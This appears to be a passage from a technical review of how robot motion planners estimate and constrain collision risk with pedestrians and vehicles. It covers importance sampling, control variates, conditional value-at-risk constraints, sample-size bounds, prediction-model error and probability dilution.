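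A control variate corrects the count with a second quantity h whose average the designer already knows. Suppose h is 1 for a swerve and 0 for any other walk. Its true average is 0.01. If the sample contains too many swerves, its collision count is probably too high as well, so the planner subtracts a multiple c of the excess:

p̂_c(x) = p̂(x) − c · ( average of h in the sample − 0.01 )

The best c multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between h and the collision marks. Here ρ² is about 0.8 and the best c is 0.8, so the variance again falls fivefold. A sample without any swerve would then give exactly the right answer, 0.8%. But the planner normally has to estimate c from the same samples, and it can't do that if they contain no swerve.

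| Method, with 100 samples | Standard error, in percentage points | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.89 | – |
| Control variate with the best c | 0.40 | 5-fold |
| Stratified, 1 swerve and 99 ordinary walks | 0.40 | 5-fold |
| Importance sampling, half swerves | 0.098 | 83-fold |
| Stratified, 50 swerves and 50 ordinary walks | 0.057 | 248-fold |

These savings depend on the ordinary walks being safe. If 1% of them collide, the total risk is about 1.8%, and importance sampling with half swerves has a variance 11% larger than plain sampling, because half the samples go to swerves while ordinary walks cause most of the uncertainty. The best stratified split uses about 4 swerves in 100 samples and has a variance 40% smaller than plain sampling.

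In certifying a plan, too, the large saving from stratification comes from knowing in advance where the danger is. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the geometry guarantees that ordinary walks can't reach the robot. The plan then meets the limit if at most 10% of swerves collide, and 29 collision-free swerves establish this with 95% confidence. Plain sampling needs 2,995 samples. But if the designer has to test the ordinary walks too, they might allot nine tenths of the allowed risk to those walks. Testing the walks then takes 3,294 samples and testing the swerves takes another 299, which together is more than plain sampling needs.

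A general proposal produces many different weights, so the binomial count no longer applies. Planners commonly report the estimated standard error instead, which relies on a large-sample approximation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with an error bound that holds with a given confidence for a finite number of samples.

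### Measured savings for uncertain robot motion

The most detailed robotics experiments concern a robot whose own motion is uncertain, because of disturbances and noisy sensors, among stationary obstacles. Janson and colleagues built a proposal distribution from the geometry of the path. For each step, they find the obstacle points that the robot is most likely to reach. They then shift the average disturbance in the preceding steps so that the robot would, on average, arrive at one of these points. They choose the most probable shift that does this, which helps keep the weights from varying too much. The proposal mixes the shifted distributions, with more samples for points where a collision is more likely.

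They combine this with a control variate based on Boole's inequality. They place a straight boundary near each obstacle point and count how often a sampled path crosses one. A formula gives the expected count. The count is a poor estimate of the collision risk, but it had a correlation of about 0.8 with actual collisions. A control variate with that correlation cuts the variance almost threefold by itself.

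The planner adjusted its path until the collision risk was close to 1%. A full planning run used about 1,700 to 3,000 samples on average, depending on the test system. In three of the five systems, this was roughly 270 samples per path evaluated. Janson and colleagues note that plain sampling could not have certified that even one path had a risk between 0.9% and 1.1% using all the samples from a run. A run still took about 5 to 10 seconds on a single processor.

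Schmerling and Pavone (2016) extended the approach to nonlinear motion and robots of realistic shape in *Evaluating Trajectory Collision Probability through Adaptive Importance Sampling for Safe Motion Planning*. They tested it on a simulated aeroplane flying past obstacles for 13 seconds, with a collision risk of about 0.4%. Many of the aeroplane's likely collisions overlap. For example, a gust that makes a wing strike an obstacle at one step may also make the tail strike it at the next. A fixed mixture can therefore give too many samples to some kinds of collision and too few to others.

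Their proposal distribution mixes nine distributions, each aimed at a likely collision, with the original distribution of disturbances. After every 20 samples, the algorithm changes the proportions of the mixture to reduce the variance. Keeping the original distribution in the mixture, which is called defensive importance sampling, guards against any collisions that the other nine miss.

| Method | Average standard error with 1,000 samples, in percentage points | Computing time |
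|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.209 | 2.3 s |
| Fixed mixture | 0.048 | 4.5 s |
| Adaptive mixture | 0.043 | 4.5 s |

The adaptive mixture cut the variance about 24-fold, or about 12-fold for equal computing time, since calculating the weights roughly doubled the time. On average, adapting the proportions improved little on the fixed mixture. It helped more visibly in an example run in which the fixed mixture twice drew a collision with a very large weight.

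The adaptive method gave a usable estimate in about 2 seconds. This is fast enough to check a 13-second flight before it starts, but far too slow for a robot that replans every tenth of a second. Parallel computing would shorten the computation. Schmerling and Pavone left uncertain environments, which would include moving pedestrians, to future work.

### Rare behaviour of other road users

For moving obstacles, planners have mostly applied importance sampling to other people's intentions. Danesh and colleagues trained a neural network to propose how often a planner should sample each possible route of 20 nearby road users. The network learns the sampling probabilities that make the planner's expected result worst, while the planner looks for the best response. Importance weights correct for the changed probabilities, so in principle the planner doesn't treat reckless driving as more common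 than it is.

In 400 simulated test runs through dense traffic, the learned proposal led to 0.007 collisions per 1,000 time steps, compared with 0.014 and 0.016 for two hand-made proposals. The vehicle with the learned proposal also travelled farther, so its lower collision rate didn't come from standing still. The comparison supports learning the proposal, but it doesn't measure the gain over plain sampling because all three planners changed the sampling probabilities.

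*BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compares plain sampling with importance sampling, which emphasises critical behaviour by other vehicles. Its planner first chooses a manoeuvre, such as a lane change, and then uses the samples to refine the trajectory. In 100 traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, the collision rate was 1% with plain sampling in the refinement step and 0% with importance sampling. With so few collisions, the size of the improvement is uncertain. The average time to reach the goal hardly changed (41.39 and 41.44 seconds). Both this planner and the one by Danesh and colleagues maximise an expected reward that includes a penalty for collisions, so neither experiment tests a chance constraint.

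Importance sampling has made more progress in testing vehicles before they drive, where computing time matters less. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learning-based methods to a commercial self-driving truck system and found failures where plain sampling found none. A list of failures helps engineers repair the system, but it doesn't by itself give the probability of those failures.

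### Where importance sampling fails

Calculating the weights requires the density of each sample under both distributions. Many learned predictors can generate a trajectory but can't calculate its density. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) gives this as one reason why standard importance sampling doesn't carry over to sequential problems. If the predictor first picks a mode with a known probability, the planner can change just the mode probabilities, and then it doesn't need trajectory densities. Another option is a normalizing flow, a reversible network that turns simple random noise into trajectories. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) applies importance sampling to the noise, whose density is easy to calculate.

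Subset simulation avoids the density ratio by treating a rare event as a chain of more likely events, as *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes. For example, the pedestrian might come within 2 metres of the robot in 10% of futures, within 1.2 metres in 10% of those, and within 0.6 metres in 10% of those, so the collision risk is 0.1%. If the stages were independent, 300 samples per stage would give a relative error of about 30%, compared with 105% for 900 plain samples. The method works best when danger builds up gradually. A swerve that begins with a sudden decision may have no intermediate stage to start from.

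A good proposal also depends on the plan. Suppose a proposal makes half of all samples swerves to the left, which suits a robot passing on that side. If a plan is at risk only from a swerve to the right, which has a 1% probability, this proposal doubles the variance compared with plain sampling. An optimiser that compares 400 candidates on one set of samples can't use a proposal made for one of them without worsening the estimates for others. Choi and colleagues mention a method that reduces the sample size for all decisions at once, but it relies on special structure, such as independent yes-or-no uncertainties. A more practical choice for a robot is to search with a broad proposal, then check the chosen plan on fresh samples from a proposal made for that plan.

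Large weights are the most dangerous failure because the estimate can still look precise. If the example included a second dangerous movement that had a probability of 0.5% and always caused a collision, and the proposal drew it only once in 10,000 samples, its weight would be 50. About 99% of sets of 100 samples would miss it and give an estimate near 0.8% instead of the true 1.3%, with a reported standard error of only 0.1 percentage points. The actual variance would be about 19 times that of plain sampling. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes proposals that cover every local mode of the dangerous set, but this requires finding all the modes first.

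If half of the samples are drawn from the prediction model itself, no weight can exceed 2, and the variance is at most about twice that of plain sampling, however badly the designer chose the other half. The swerve example keeps its roughly 80-fold saving. Movements that have zero probability under the prediction model are still missing from the estimate because their weight is zero.

This safeguard becomes more important as the number of road users grows, because Jin and colleagues, among others, multiply their individual weights. If five pedestrians each have a 1% chance of swerving and the proposal makes each swerve half the time, nobody swerves in only 3% of samples, compared with 95% under the prediction model, so each of those samples has a weight of about 30. With 20 pedestrians, the weight is about 860,000 and such a sample appears about once in a million draws. It is much safer to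 draw half the samples from the model and make one randomly chosen pedestrian swerve in each of the others.

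## Severity of violations and conditional value-at-risk

A collision mark is the same for a graze and a full-speed impact. Drawing more samples doesn't help, because the violation probability doesn't depend on how severe the violations are. The table compares two plans for crossing the footpath, using 100 trajectory samples for each. It lists the worst values of g in metres, so a positive number is the depth by which the robot and the pedestrian would overlap.

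| | Four colliding samples | Fifth-worst sample | All other samples | Estimated risk | Average of the worst five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.02 each | −0.10 | −0.30 or lower | 4% | −0.004 |
| Plan B | 0.50 each | −0.10 | −0.30 or lower | 4% | 0.38 |

Plan A grazes the pedestrian in four samples, and plan B brings the robot's centre within 10 centimetres of the pedestrian's in four. A rule that only counts violations treats the plans alike, so the optimiser will choose plan B if it is slightly faster. The last column gives the sampled conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at η = 0.05. A constraint that the sampled CVaR be at most zero accepts plan A and rejects plan B.

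### Value-at-risk and CVaR

The value-at-risk (VaR) of a plan is the smallest level τ that g exceeds with probability at most η:

VaR_η(g) = smallest τ with P( g > τ ) ≤ η

Requiring VaR to be at most zero is the chance constraint in other words. CVaR is the average of g over its worst η fraction of futures. Rockafellar and Uryasev's *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), written for investment portfolios, made it practical to optimise with this formula:

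CVaR_η(g) = minimum over τ of [ τ + (1/η) · E( max(g − τ, 0) ) ]

Raising τ by a centimetre adds a centimetre to the first term and takes P(g > τ)/η centimetres off the second. The total therefore falls as long as P(g > τ) is greater than η, and it reaches its minimum at the VaR, where it equals the average of g over the worst η fraction of futures. For plan B, τ = −0.10 gives −0.10 + 20 × (0.04 × 0.60) = 0.38 metres, as in the table.

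CVaR is the average over the worst η fraction of values, and VaR is the smallest value in that fraction, so CVaR is never below VaR. If CVaR is at most zero, VaR is too, so the plan satisfies the chance constraint.

The sampled version shows how this works. Write the threshold as τ = −a, with a above zero. The constraint then requires

max(g₁ + a, 0) + … + max(g_N + a, 0) ≤ ηN · a

The right-hand side limits the sum on the left. Each collision adds more than *a* to that sum, so fewer than *ηN* samples can collide. Deep collisions add several times *a*, and samples in which the robot passes within *a* of colliding add less than *a*. With *a* = 0.10 metres, the limit for 100 samples is 0.50 metres. Plan A's sum is 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 metres and plan B's is 2.40 metres, so only plan A satisfies the constraint.

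### How much stricter CVaR is

The extra strictness depends on the tail of g. Assa, Lin and Wang (2022), in *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE*, study the factor by which the tail probability has to grow when CVaR replaces VaR and the resulting number should stay the same. Dividing η by this factor gives the chance limit to which a CVaR constraint at zero is equivalent:

| Tail of g | Factor | A CVaR limit of 5% acts like a chance limit of |
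|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2 | 2.5% |
| Gaussian | about 2.5 | 2.0% |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 1.8% |
| Heavy (a Pareto-type tail with index 0.5) | 4 | 1.25% |

For the Gaussian case, *Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists the number of standard deviations each risk measure requires. At 5%, CVaR requires 2.06 and a chance constraint requires 1.645. With a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the expected clearance must therefore be 0.62 metres under CVaR, compared with 0.49 metres under the chance constraint.

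If g is Gaussian, CVaR provides no separate information about severity. *Gaussian behaviors and stochastic data-driven control*, a 2026 analysis of predictive control, points out that the chance constraint and the CVaR constraint then have the same form and differ only in the weight on the standard deviation. CVaR becomes a different kind of constraint when the tail has an unusual shape, as with a pedestrian who rarely turns back but is directly in the way after doing so.

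A designer can offset the added strictness by raising η. Assa and colleagues report that the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed replacing a VaR at 1% with a CVaR at 2.5%, and the two are roughly equal for normally distributed losses. For a Gaussian g, a CVaR limit of about 12.5% is as strict as a chance limit of 5%, and it is stricter for heavier tails. For an arbitrary distribution, the CVaR limit guarantees only that the violation probability is at most 12.5%.

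### The sample average approximation of CVaR

Lew and colleagues apply SAA to the CVaR of the worst value over the whole horizon and all obstacles. Constraining each step separately can miss collisions that are spread across the horizon. Suppose that at each of 40 steps a different 1% of futures overlap an obstacle by 0.10 metres, while all others clear every obstacle by 0.30 metres. The CVaR over the worst 5% of futures at any single step is (0.10 − 4 × 0.30)/5 = −0.22 metres, so the plan satisfies a separate constraint at each step. But 40% of futures contain a collision, and the CVaR of the worst value over the horizon is +0.10 metres.

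The sampled constraint is

τ + (1/(ηN)) · [ max(g₁ − τ, 0) + … + max(g_N − τ, 0) ] ≤ 0

and the optimiser chooses τ together with the plan. The maxima have kinks, which cause trouble for solvers that rely on gradients. Lew and colleagues remove them by adding one slack variable yᵢ for each sample:

- ηNτ + y₁ + … + y_N ≤ 0
- yᵢ ≥ 0 for every sample i
- yᵢ ≥ r − ‖xₜ − δᵢ,ₜ,ⱼ‖ − τ for every sample i, step t and obstacle j

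The last line forces yᵢ to be at least as large as the worst excess in sample i. For one pedestrian, 40 steps and 100 samples, this line contains 4,000 inequalities, but each involves only one of the slack variables, so the problem is sparse. The solver can also calculate how moving the plan by a centimetre would change each constraint. A collision count doesn't provide this information, which is why Brudermüller and colleagues search without gradients.

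*Distributionally Robust Indirect-Feedback Stochastic MPC with Gelbrich Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses CVaR partly because it is convex whenever the loss is convex in the decision variables, as it is for a linear constraint. Avoiding a pedestrian is still a nonconvex problem despite the smoothness, so Lew and colleagues solve a sequence of convex approximations, which may produce a plan that is only locally optimal.

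### The finite-sample bound

Lew and colleagues also prove that, with confidence 1 − β, the true CVaR of the optimised plan is at most ε if

N ≥ ( C + h · √(2 ln(1/β)) )² / ε²

Here h is the largest size the expression τ + max(g − τ, 0)/η can take, and C grows with the number of control variables and with how sharply the constraint responds to them. The bound holds for all plans at once, so it covers the selection bias. If the zero in the sampled constraint is replaced by −ε, the bound guarantees that the true CVaR is at most zero.

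The proof needs four assumptions:

1. The equations of motion change at a limited rate as the state and the controls change.
2. The cost and constraint functions also change at a limited rate, and the constraint functions are bounded.
3. Finitely many numbers from a closed and bounded set describe the controls.
4. The uncertain starting state and parameters have finite variance and don't depend on the later disturbances.

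Lew and colleagues call these assumptions mild, while Brudermüller and colleagues call the continuity requirements strong and doubt that they always hold in practice. Both descriptions can be right. The distance to a pedestrian satisfies the second assumption, but a model in which the pedestrian stops instantly when the robot comes within 2 metres violates the first.

The bound is far too loose for choosing N. On the footpath the overlap can reach 0.6 metres, so h is at least 0.6/0.05 = 12 metres at η = 0.05. For ε = 5 centimetres and 95% confidence, the bound then requires about 345,000 samples, even with C set to zero. Lew and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is conservative and use simulations to show that far fewer samples are enough.

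### Results with 50 samples

In their main test, Lew and colleagues simulated a drone carrying a payload of uncertain mass past three obstacles of uncertain shape under random disturbances. They planned each flight with 50 samples, repeated this 30 times for each risk limit, and checked the plans on 10,000 new samples. They compared the method with a baseline that approximates the drone's state as Gaussian and uses Boole's inequality to divide the allowed risk among steps and obstacles. The table shows medians over the 30 runs, and the cost is the control effort.

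| Risk limit η | Violations, CVaR | Validated CVaR | Cost, CVaR | Violations, Gaussian baseline | Cost, Gaussian baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1% | 0.01 | 76.6 | 1.3% | 69.9 |
| 10% | 5.6% | 0.04 | 54.0 | 2.3% | 61.8 |
| 20% | 8.4% | 0.02 | 48.3 | 3.9% | 54.5 |
| 30% | 11.7% | 0.00 | 46.0 | 6.0% | 50.7 |

A planner that ignored the uncertainty violated the constraint in 73.8% of futures, at a cost of 31.4.

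The median violation rate was below the limit in every row, but the validated CVaR was above zero in three of the four. In those three, the typical plan broke the CVaR constraint that the optimiser had enforced on its samples, and met the chance constraint only because CVaR is stricter. The excess was small, because the loss for these ellipsoidal obstacles is 1 minus a scaled squared distance, so a loss of 0.04 corresponds to a point about 2% of the way from the surface to the centre.

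If the tail were Gaussian, plans with a CVaR of zero would have violation rates of 2.0%, 4.0%, 8.1% and 12.3%. The measured rates are close to these, except at the 10% risk limit, where the validated CVaR was also highest. Most of the gap between the risk limit and the measured risk thus seems to come from CVaR itself, so the gap isn't evidence that 50 samples leave a margin for sampling error. The medians also don't show how many of the 30 plans exceeded the limit.

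Lew and colleagues describe the Gaussian baseline as overly conservative. That fits the results at limits of 10% and above, where the baseline had a worse objective value and used less of the allowed risk. At 5%, however, it was safer and had a better objective value.

CVaR was much more cautious in another test, in which a one-legged robot had to jump as far as possible without slipping. With 30 samples and a 5% limit, the robot slipped in 0.5% of futures, and even with a 50% limit it slipped in only 7.1%.

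### CVaR's own tail problem

A sampled CVaR averages only about the worst ηN values. With 50 samples and η = 0.05, it averages 2.5 values, counting the two worst samples fully and the third-worst at half weight. For a fixed plan and a Gaussian g with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the standard error of this estimate is about 10 centimetres. With 1,000 samples, it is still more than 2 centimetres.

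The estimate is also too low on average. *Stochastic approximation of CVaR-based variational inequalities* (2020) notes that it is biased but converges to the true value. The bias arises because the formula picks the τ that gives the lowest result on the particular sample. In the Gaussian example with 50 samples, the bias is about 3 centimetres before any selection of the plan.

When ηN is 1 or less, the sampled CVaR equals the single worst value, so the plan must avoid a collision in every sample, which is scenario optimisation. With 50 samples, limits of 1% and 2% therefore give the optimiser the same problem. Lew and colleagues ran both in a simulation of a car approaching a pedestrian. The costs were nearly equal, at 56.3 and 56.1, and the violation rates were 0.2% and 0.3%. These rates are well within both limits, but 50 collision-free samples aren't enough to establish that. Even for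 a fixed plan, they only bound the risk below 5.8% with 95% confidence.

A sampled CVaR also can't be higher than the worst value drawn. Suppose 1% of futures contain a swerve that causes an overlap of 0.50 metres, and the robot clears the pedestrian by 0.05 metres in all others. The true CVaR at 5% is (0.50 − 4 × 0.05)/5 = 0.06 metres, so the plan should fail. But 61% of draws of 50 samples contain no swerve, and in those the sampled CVaR is −0.05 metres and the plan passes.

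Extreme value theory offers a partial remedy by fitting a curve to the largest values and extrapolating beyond them. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) reports that such an estimator can be significantly more accurate than the sample average for heavy-tailed distributions. However, a curve fitted to ordinary walks won't predict a swerve, because a swerve is a separate kind of movement. Importance sampling can help if the designer knows which movements to look for.

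Overlap depth on the footpath cannot exceed 0.6 metres, but losses such as repair costs may have no upper limit. In *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove that the error of a sampled CVaR shrinks more slowly as samples are added when losses are heavy-tailed. They also prove that a single observation can then change which decision looks best, even if the true best decision is clearly better than the others.

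### Choosing a loss that measures severity

CVaR is informative about severity only if the loss is. Suppose a designer applies it to the collision marks instead of the distances. The worst 5% of futures for plan A then consist of the 4% that collide, with a mark of 1, and another 1% with a mark of 0. The average is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and it is 0.8 for plan B too. For a violation probability p of at most η, Brudermüller and colleagues show that the CVaR of the mark is p/η. Requiring it to be at most c is the same as requiring

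p ≤ c · η

which is an ordinary chance constraint with a lower limit. In their simulations with moving obstacles, they set η = 0.2 and c = 0.6, so the effective limit was 12%. The robot with this constraint reached its goal less often as the number of samples grew. The experiment shows the cost of a lower risk limit, and it has no bearing on whether CVaR reduces severe collisions.

An unsigned distance also fails to measure severity once the robot and the obstacle touch. It stays at zero from then on, so a graze and a direct hit count the same. *DR2-MPPI* (2026), which adds the CVaR of predicted obstacle positions to a planner's cost, uses a signed clearance that keeps growing after the two overlap.

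Even signed depth is only a rough measure of harm because it leaves out speed. A 60-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of 7.5 joules at 0.5 metres per second and 120 joules at 2 metres per second. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) combines collision probability with a severity model that is based on kinetic energy and also distinguishes between the ways two vehicles can hit each other.

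Impact energy needs a different limit from distance. It is zero without a collision and positive with one, so limiting its CVaR to zero would require a collision probability of zero. The limit must therefore be positive, say 10 joules. If the CVaR at η = 0.05 is at most 10 joules, impacts above 10 joules have a probability of at most 5%, but gentler impacts can have a higher probability.

### Which constraint to use

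A chance constraint is easier to explain and check than a constraint on conditional value-at-risk. It doesn't require a scale for comparing the severity of a graze and a direct hit, and a binomial test on fresh samples gives an exact guarantee for any distribution. It suits a robot whose possible collisions are all about equally harmful, or one that moves too slowly for any collision to do much damage.

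The case for CVaR is strongest where collisions differ greatly in severity. Schießl and colleagues object that chance constraints in MPC limit how often violations happen but not how large the rare ones are. For linear systems, they prove that a controller with CVaR constraints can keep finding a feasible plan and continues to meet those constraints as it replans. Their constraints are linear and apply to each time step separately, so the result doesn't cover a whole trajectory among pedestrians. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) calls CVaR indispensable for preventing severe outcomes, but warns that computing it may be too slow for real-time use.

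CVaR doesn't rule out severe collisions either, because it averages them with harmless futures. If a plan has a 0.5% risk of a 0.50-metre overlap and clears the pedestrian by 0.10 metres in the rest of its worst 5%, its CVaR is (0.5 × 0.50 − 4.5 × 0.10)/5 = −0.04 metres, so it satisfies the constraint. If the clearance in those other futures increases to 0.30 metres, the constraint allows a risk of almost 1.9% of the same overlap.

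A designer who wants a firm limit on severe collisions can count them separately, for example by allowing a 5% risk of any contact and a 0.5% risk of an overlap deeper than 0.30 metres. Checking the second limit at 95% confidence requires at least 598 fresh samples. CVaR can still guide the search, since it gives the solver a smooth constraint that favours shallower overlaps. The designer can then use the two counts to decide whether the robot may execute the plan.

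## Errors in the model that generates the samples

A collision count and a CVaR both describe pedestrians as the prediction model generates them. More trajectory samples bring the estimate closer to the collision probability under that model, which can differ greatly from the share of real walks that would hit the robot. The total error is a sum of two parts:

p̂ − p_real = ( p̂ − p_model ) + ( p_model − p_real )

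The first bracket is the sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The second is the model error. It doesn't contain N, so drawing more samples can't reduce it.

Suppose a robot's fixed plan has a 2% collision risk under the model but would lead to a collision 8% of the time with real pedestrians. The risk limit is 5%, and the robot applies the binomial test at 95% confidence.

| N | Typical sampling error, in percentage points | Model error, in percentage points | The plan passes |
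|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.4 | 6 | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.44 | 6 | over 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.014 | 6 | over 99% |

If the model were correct, the test would accept a plan this dangerous less than 5% of the time at any of these sample sizes. Because the model is wrong, a larger sample makes acceptance more likely by removing the chance rejections that sometimes stopped the robot at N = 100. A million samples give an estimate very close to 2.00%, which is 6 percentage points too low. Fresh samples don't correct the error, since they come from the same model.

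### Sources of model error

The model may lack a behaviour altogether. *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving system that derives another vehicle's possible manoeuvres from the road geometry. At a four-way intersection, the vehicle can keep straight, turn left or turn right. A planner that samples from this list will eventually draw a rare manoeuvre that is on it if N is large enough, but it will never draw a U-turn. On the footpath, a model that omits pedestrians who turn back could produce the error in the table. If 6% of real pedestrians turn back into the robot's path and 2% of the others collide with it, the true risk is about 8%.

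A wrong spread can do the same damage. For a single Gaussian constraint, an expected clearance of 0.41 metres gives a 2% risk if the standard deviation is 0.20 metres and about 8% if it is 0.29. The accuracy of the standard deviation depends on how many real walks the designer used to fit it, not on N. With 20 walks, the typical error is about 16%. *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour, 2021) bounds the errors of a mean and covariance estimated from limited data and tightens the chance constraint to allow for them. The guarantee assumes that the uncertainty is Gaussian, so it doesn't cover a missing second peak.

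Models also lose correlations, both between people, as with the two friends on the footpath, and within the forecast for one obstacle. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) simulates a tracker whose errors have standard deviations of 0.30 metres in position and 0.20 metres per second in speed. If these errors are independent, the forecast 3 seconds ahead has a standard deviation of √(0.30² + (3 × 0.20)²) = 0.67 metres. If their correlation is 0.9, it is 0.88 metres. A 95% interval that assumes independence then contains the true position only 86.5% of the time, although the position and speed estimates are each calibrated.

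In a simulated crossing with this correlation, a robot that assumed independence had 39.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 8.7 for one that used the true correlation. However, a low collision rate doesn't show that the model is right. With a correlation of −0.9, the same assumption made the forecast too wide. The robot had 1.7 collisions per 10,000 trials, compared with 164 under the correct model, but it stopped for 10.9 steps on average instead of 6.7.

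Finally, people react to the robot. A predictor fitted to data on people walking past a slow robot may not describe how people behave when the planner drives the robot faster.

### Comparing predicted risk with outcomes

Only outcomes from outside the model can reveal its error. Serfling and colleagues used two standard scores to compare their planner's predicted collision risks with what happened. Let p̂ₜ be the predicted risk at step t, and let cₜ be 1 if a collision occurs and 0 otherwise.

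- The Brier score is the average of (p̂ₜ − cₜ)².
- The log loss is the average of −ln p̂ₜ over steps with a collision and −ln(1 − p̂ₜ) over steps without one, taken together.

The Brier score and log loss are both proper scoring rules, so the expected score is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If collisions happen 8% of the time, a constant forecast of 2% has an expected Brier score of 0.0772 and an expected log loss of 0.332, compared with 0.0736 and 0.279 for a forecast of 8%. Log loss penalizes small predicted risks that are far too low more heavily, since a single collision at a predicted risk of 0.02% adds 8.5 to the sum.

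A plain sample average needs a small adjustment before a designer can score it with log loss. If none of 100 samples collides and a collision then happens, the loss is infinite. Adding 0.5 to the number of collisions and 1 to the number of samples, N, keeps the loss finite and changes the estimate from 0/100 to about 0.5%.

Serfling and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot driving 36 metres through a featureless corridor among pedestrians. At each time step, the planner used 20,000 Monte Carlo points in space, rather than trajectory samples, to estimate how far the robot's possible positions overlapped with those of the pedestrians. The researchers separately made the reported uncertainty of the robot's localisation and of the pedestrian prediction too small or too large. The table shows the densest of three scenes.

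| Prediction uncertainty | Localisation uncertainty | Runs reaching the goal | Average duration | Predicted risk | Measured collision rate | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small | Too small | 87.7% | 47.3 s | 0.09% | 4.8% | 1.04 |
| Too small | Too large | 47.3% | 46.7 s | 0.04% | 5.3% | 1.16 |
| Too large | Too small | 95.4% | 56.9 s | 1.59% | 4.1% | 0.13 |
| Too large | Too large | 67.3% | 47.1 s | 0.76% | 4.8% | 0.20 |

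The collision rate is the share of time steps at which the robot's centre was within 0.8 metres of a pedestrian's. The planner in every row, including the one with both uncertainties inflated, underestimated its risk by a factor of between 2.6 and more than 100. A constant forecast equal to the measured collision rate would have a log loss of about 0.17 to 0.21 in these rows, and only the planner in the third row clearly did better.

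That planner was also the slowest. When the experimenters inflated the localisation uncertainty as well, the robot sped up from 0.72 to 0.80 metres per second, its predicted risk halved, and the share of runs reaching the goal fell from 95.4% to 67.3%. One would expect a robot less sure of its position to drive more carefully. Serfling and colleagues attribute the result to probability dilution.

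### Probability dilution

A wider forecast of a pedestrian's position can put less probability in the area where a collision would occur. The next table gives the collision probability at one time step for a Gaussian forecast with the same standard deviation in both directions and a collision distance of 0.6 metres.

| Standard deviation | Forecast centred 1.2 m from the robot | Forecast centred on the robot |
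|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1.5% | 86% |
| 0.8 m | 9.2% | 25% |
| 2 m | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| 5 m | 0.7% | 0.7% |

With a limit of 5% per step, the plan in the middle column passes at 0.3 metres, fails at 0.8 and passes again at 2. At 2 metres, even a plan to drive straight at the pedestrian's most likely position passes. A sample average converges to the same numbers, so more samples don't prevent dilution.

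Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, explain when a low collision probability is misleading. If the pedestrian really moves so erratically that they could be anywhere within several metres, a collision at one particular spot is unlikely. But if the spread comes from a blurred camera image, the pedestrian is in a definite place, and worse data don't make the crossing safer. In satellite tracking, the spread usually comes from imprecise data. When the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of two satellites, the computed probability that they will miss each other is always at least 99.5%, even if they are on a collision course.

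A stricter limit does not reliably solve the problem. Balch and colleagues examined the 0.044% limit that a NASA group uses for high-risk encounters. It detects 91% of impending head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the two objects, 65% at twenty times, and none above about 34 times. They recommend a manoeuvre whenever the objects' uncertainty regions overlap, so that worse data always require more distance.

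Dilution is a plausible explanation for the corridor results, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Inflating the localisation uncertainty reduced success even more when the prediction uncertainty was too small, from 87.7% to 47.3%, so the effect doesn't require both to be inflated. The experiment changed the localisation uncertainty through the localisation filter's motion-noise settings, which may also have made the filter's position estimates worse. "Success" also means reaching the goal area, not avoiding collisions, and the collision rate rose only from 4.1% to 4.8% when success fell to 67.3%.

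It is also unclear how much the chance constraint contributed. Serfling and colleagues say it limits risk to 5% per step, but their printed rule rejects a control sequence only if its risk exceeds 95%. The planner also includes predicted risk in its cost function, so dilution could have acted through that term instead of the constraint.

The scores test only the predicted risk at the next step, 0.05 seconds ahead, and only in simulation. A pedestrian walking at 1 metre per second moves 5 centimetres in that time, so a model could score well and still be badly wrong about the rest of the 2-second horizon. A fuller test would store the predicted risk of each whole plan and compare the plan with where the pedestrians went. But the pedestrians would have reacted to the path the robot actually took, which may differ from the plan because of replanning.

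### Recalibration on held-out data

A designer can correct predicted risks using recordings that were not used to fit the model. Temperature scaling, for example, converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and divides them by a number T chosen to minimise the log loss on these held-out recordings. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) reports that this lowered a collision predictor's Brier score from 0.093 to 0.079 on 1,000 examples, using a single random seed.

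On the footpath, a temperature of T = 1.59 would turn the model's 2% into the correct 8%. The same T turns 0.9% into 5%, so the robot would have to apply a limit of 0.9% to its samples to enforce a true limit of 5%. The smallest binomial test would then need about 330 collision-free samples instead of 59. This correction works only if future crossings resemble the recorded ones and the model errs in the same way for every plan. Temperature scaling never changes which of two plans has the higher predicted risk, so if the model lacks pedestrians who turn back, scaling can't reveal which plans endanger them.

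Recalibrating the forecast itself can correct more. Baral estimated the covariance of the position and speed errors from 1,000 joint recordings. With a true correlation of 0.9, this restored the 95% interval's coverage to 95.3% and reduced collisions to 7.7 per 10,000 trials. With 250 recordings, coverage was within two percentage points of the target in over 92% of repetitions.

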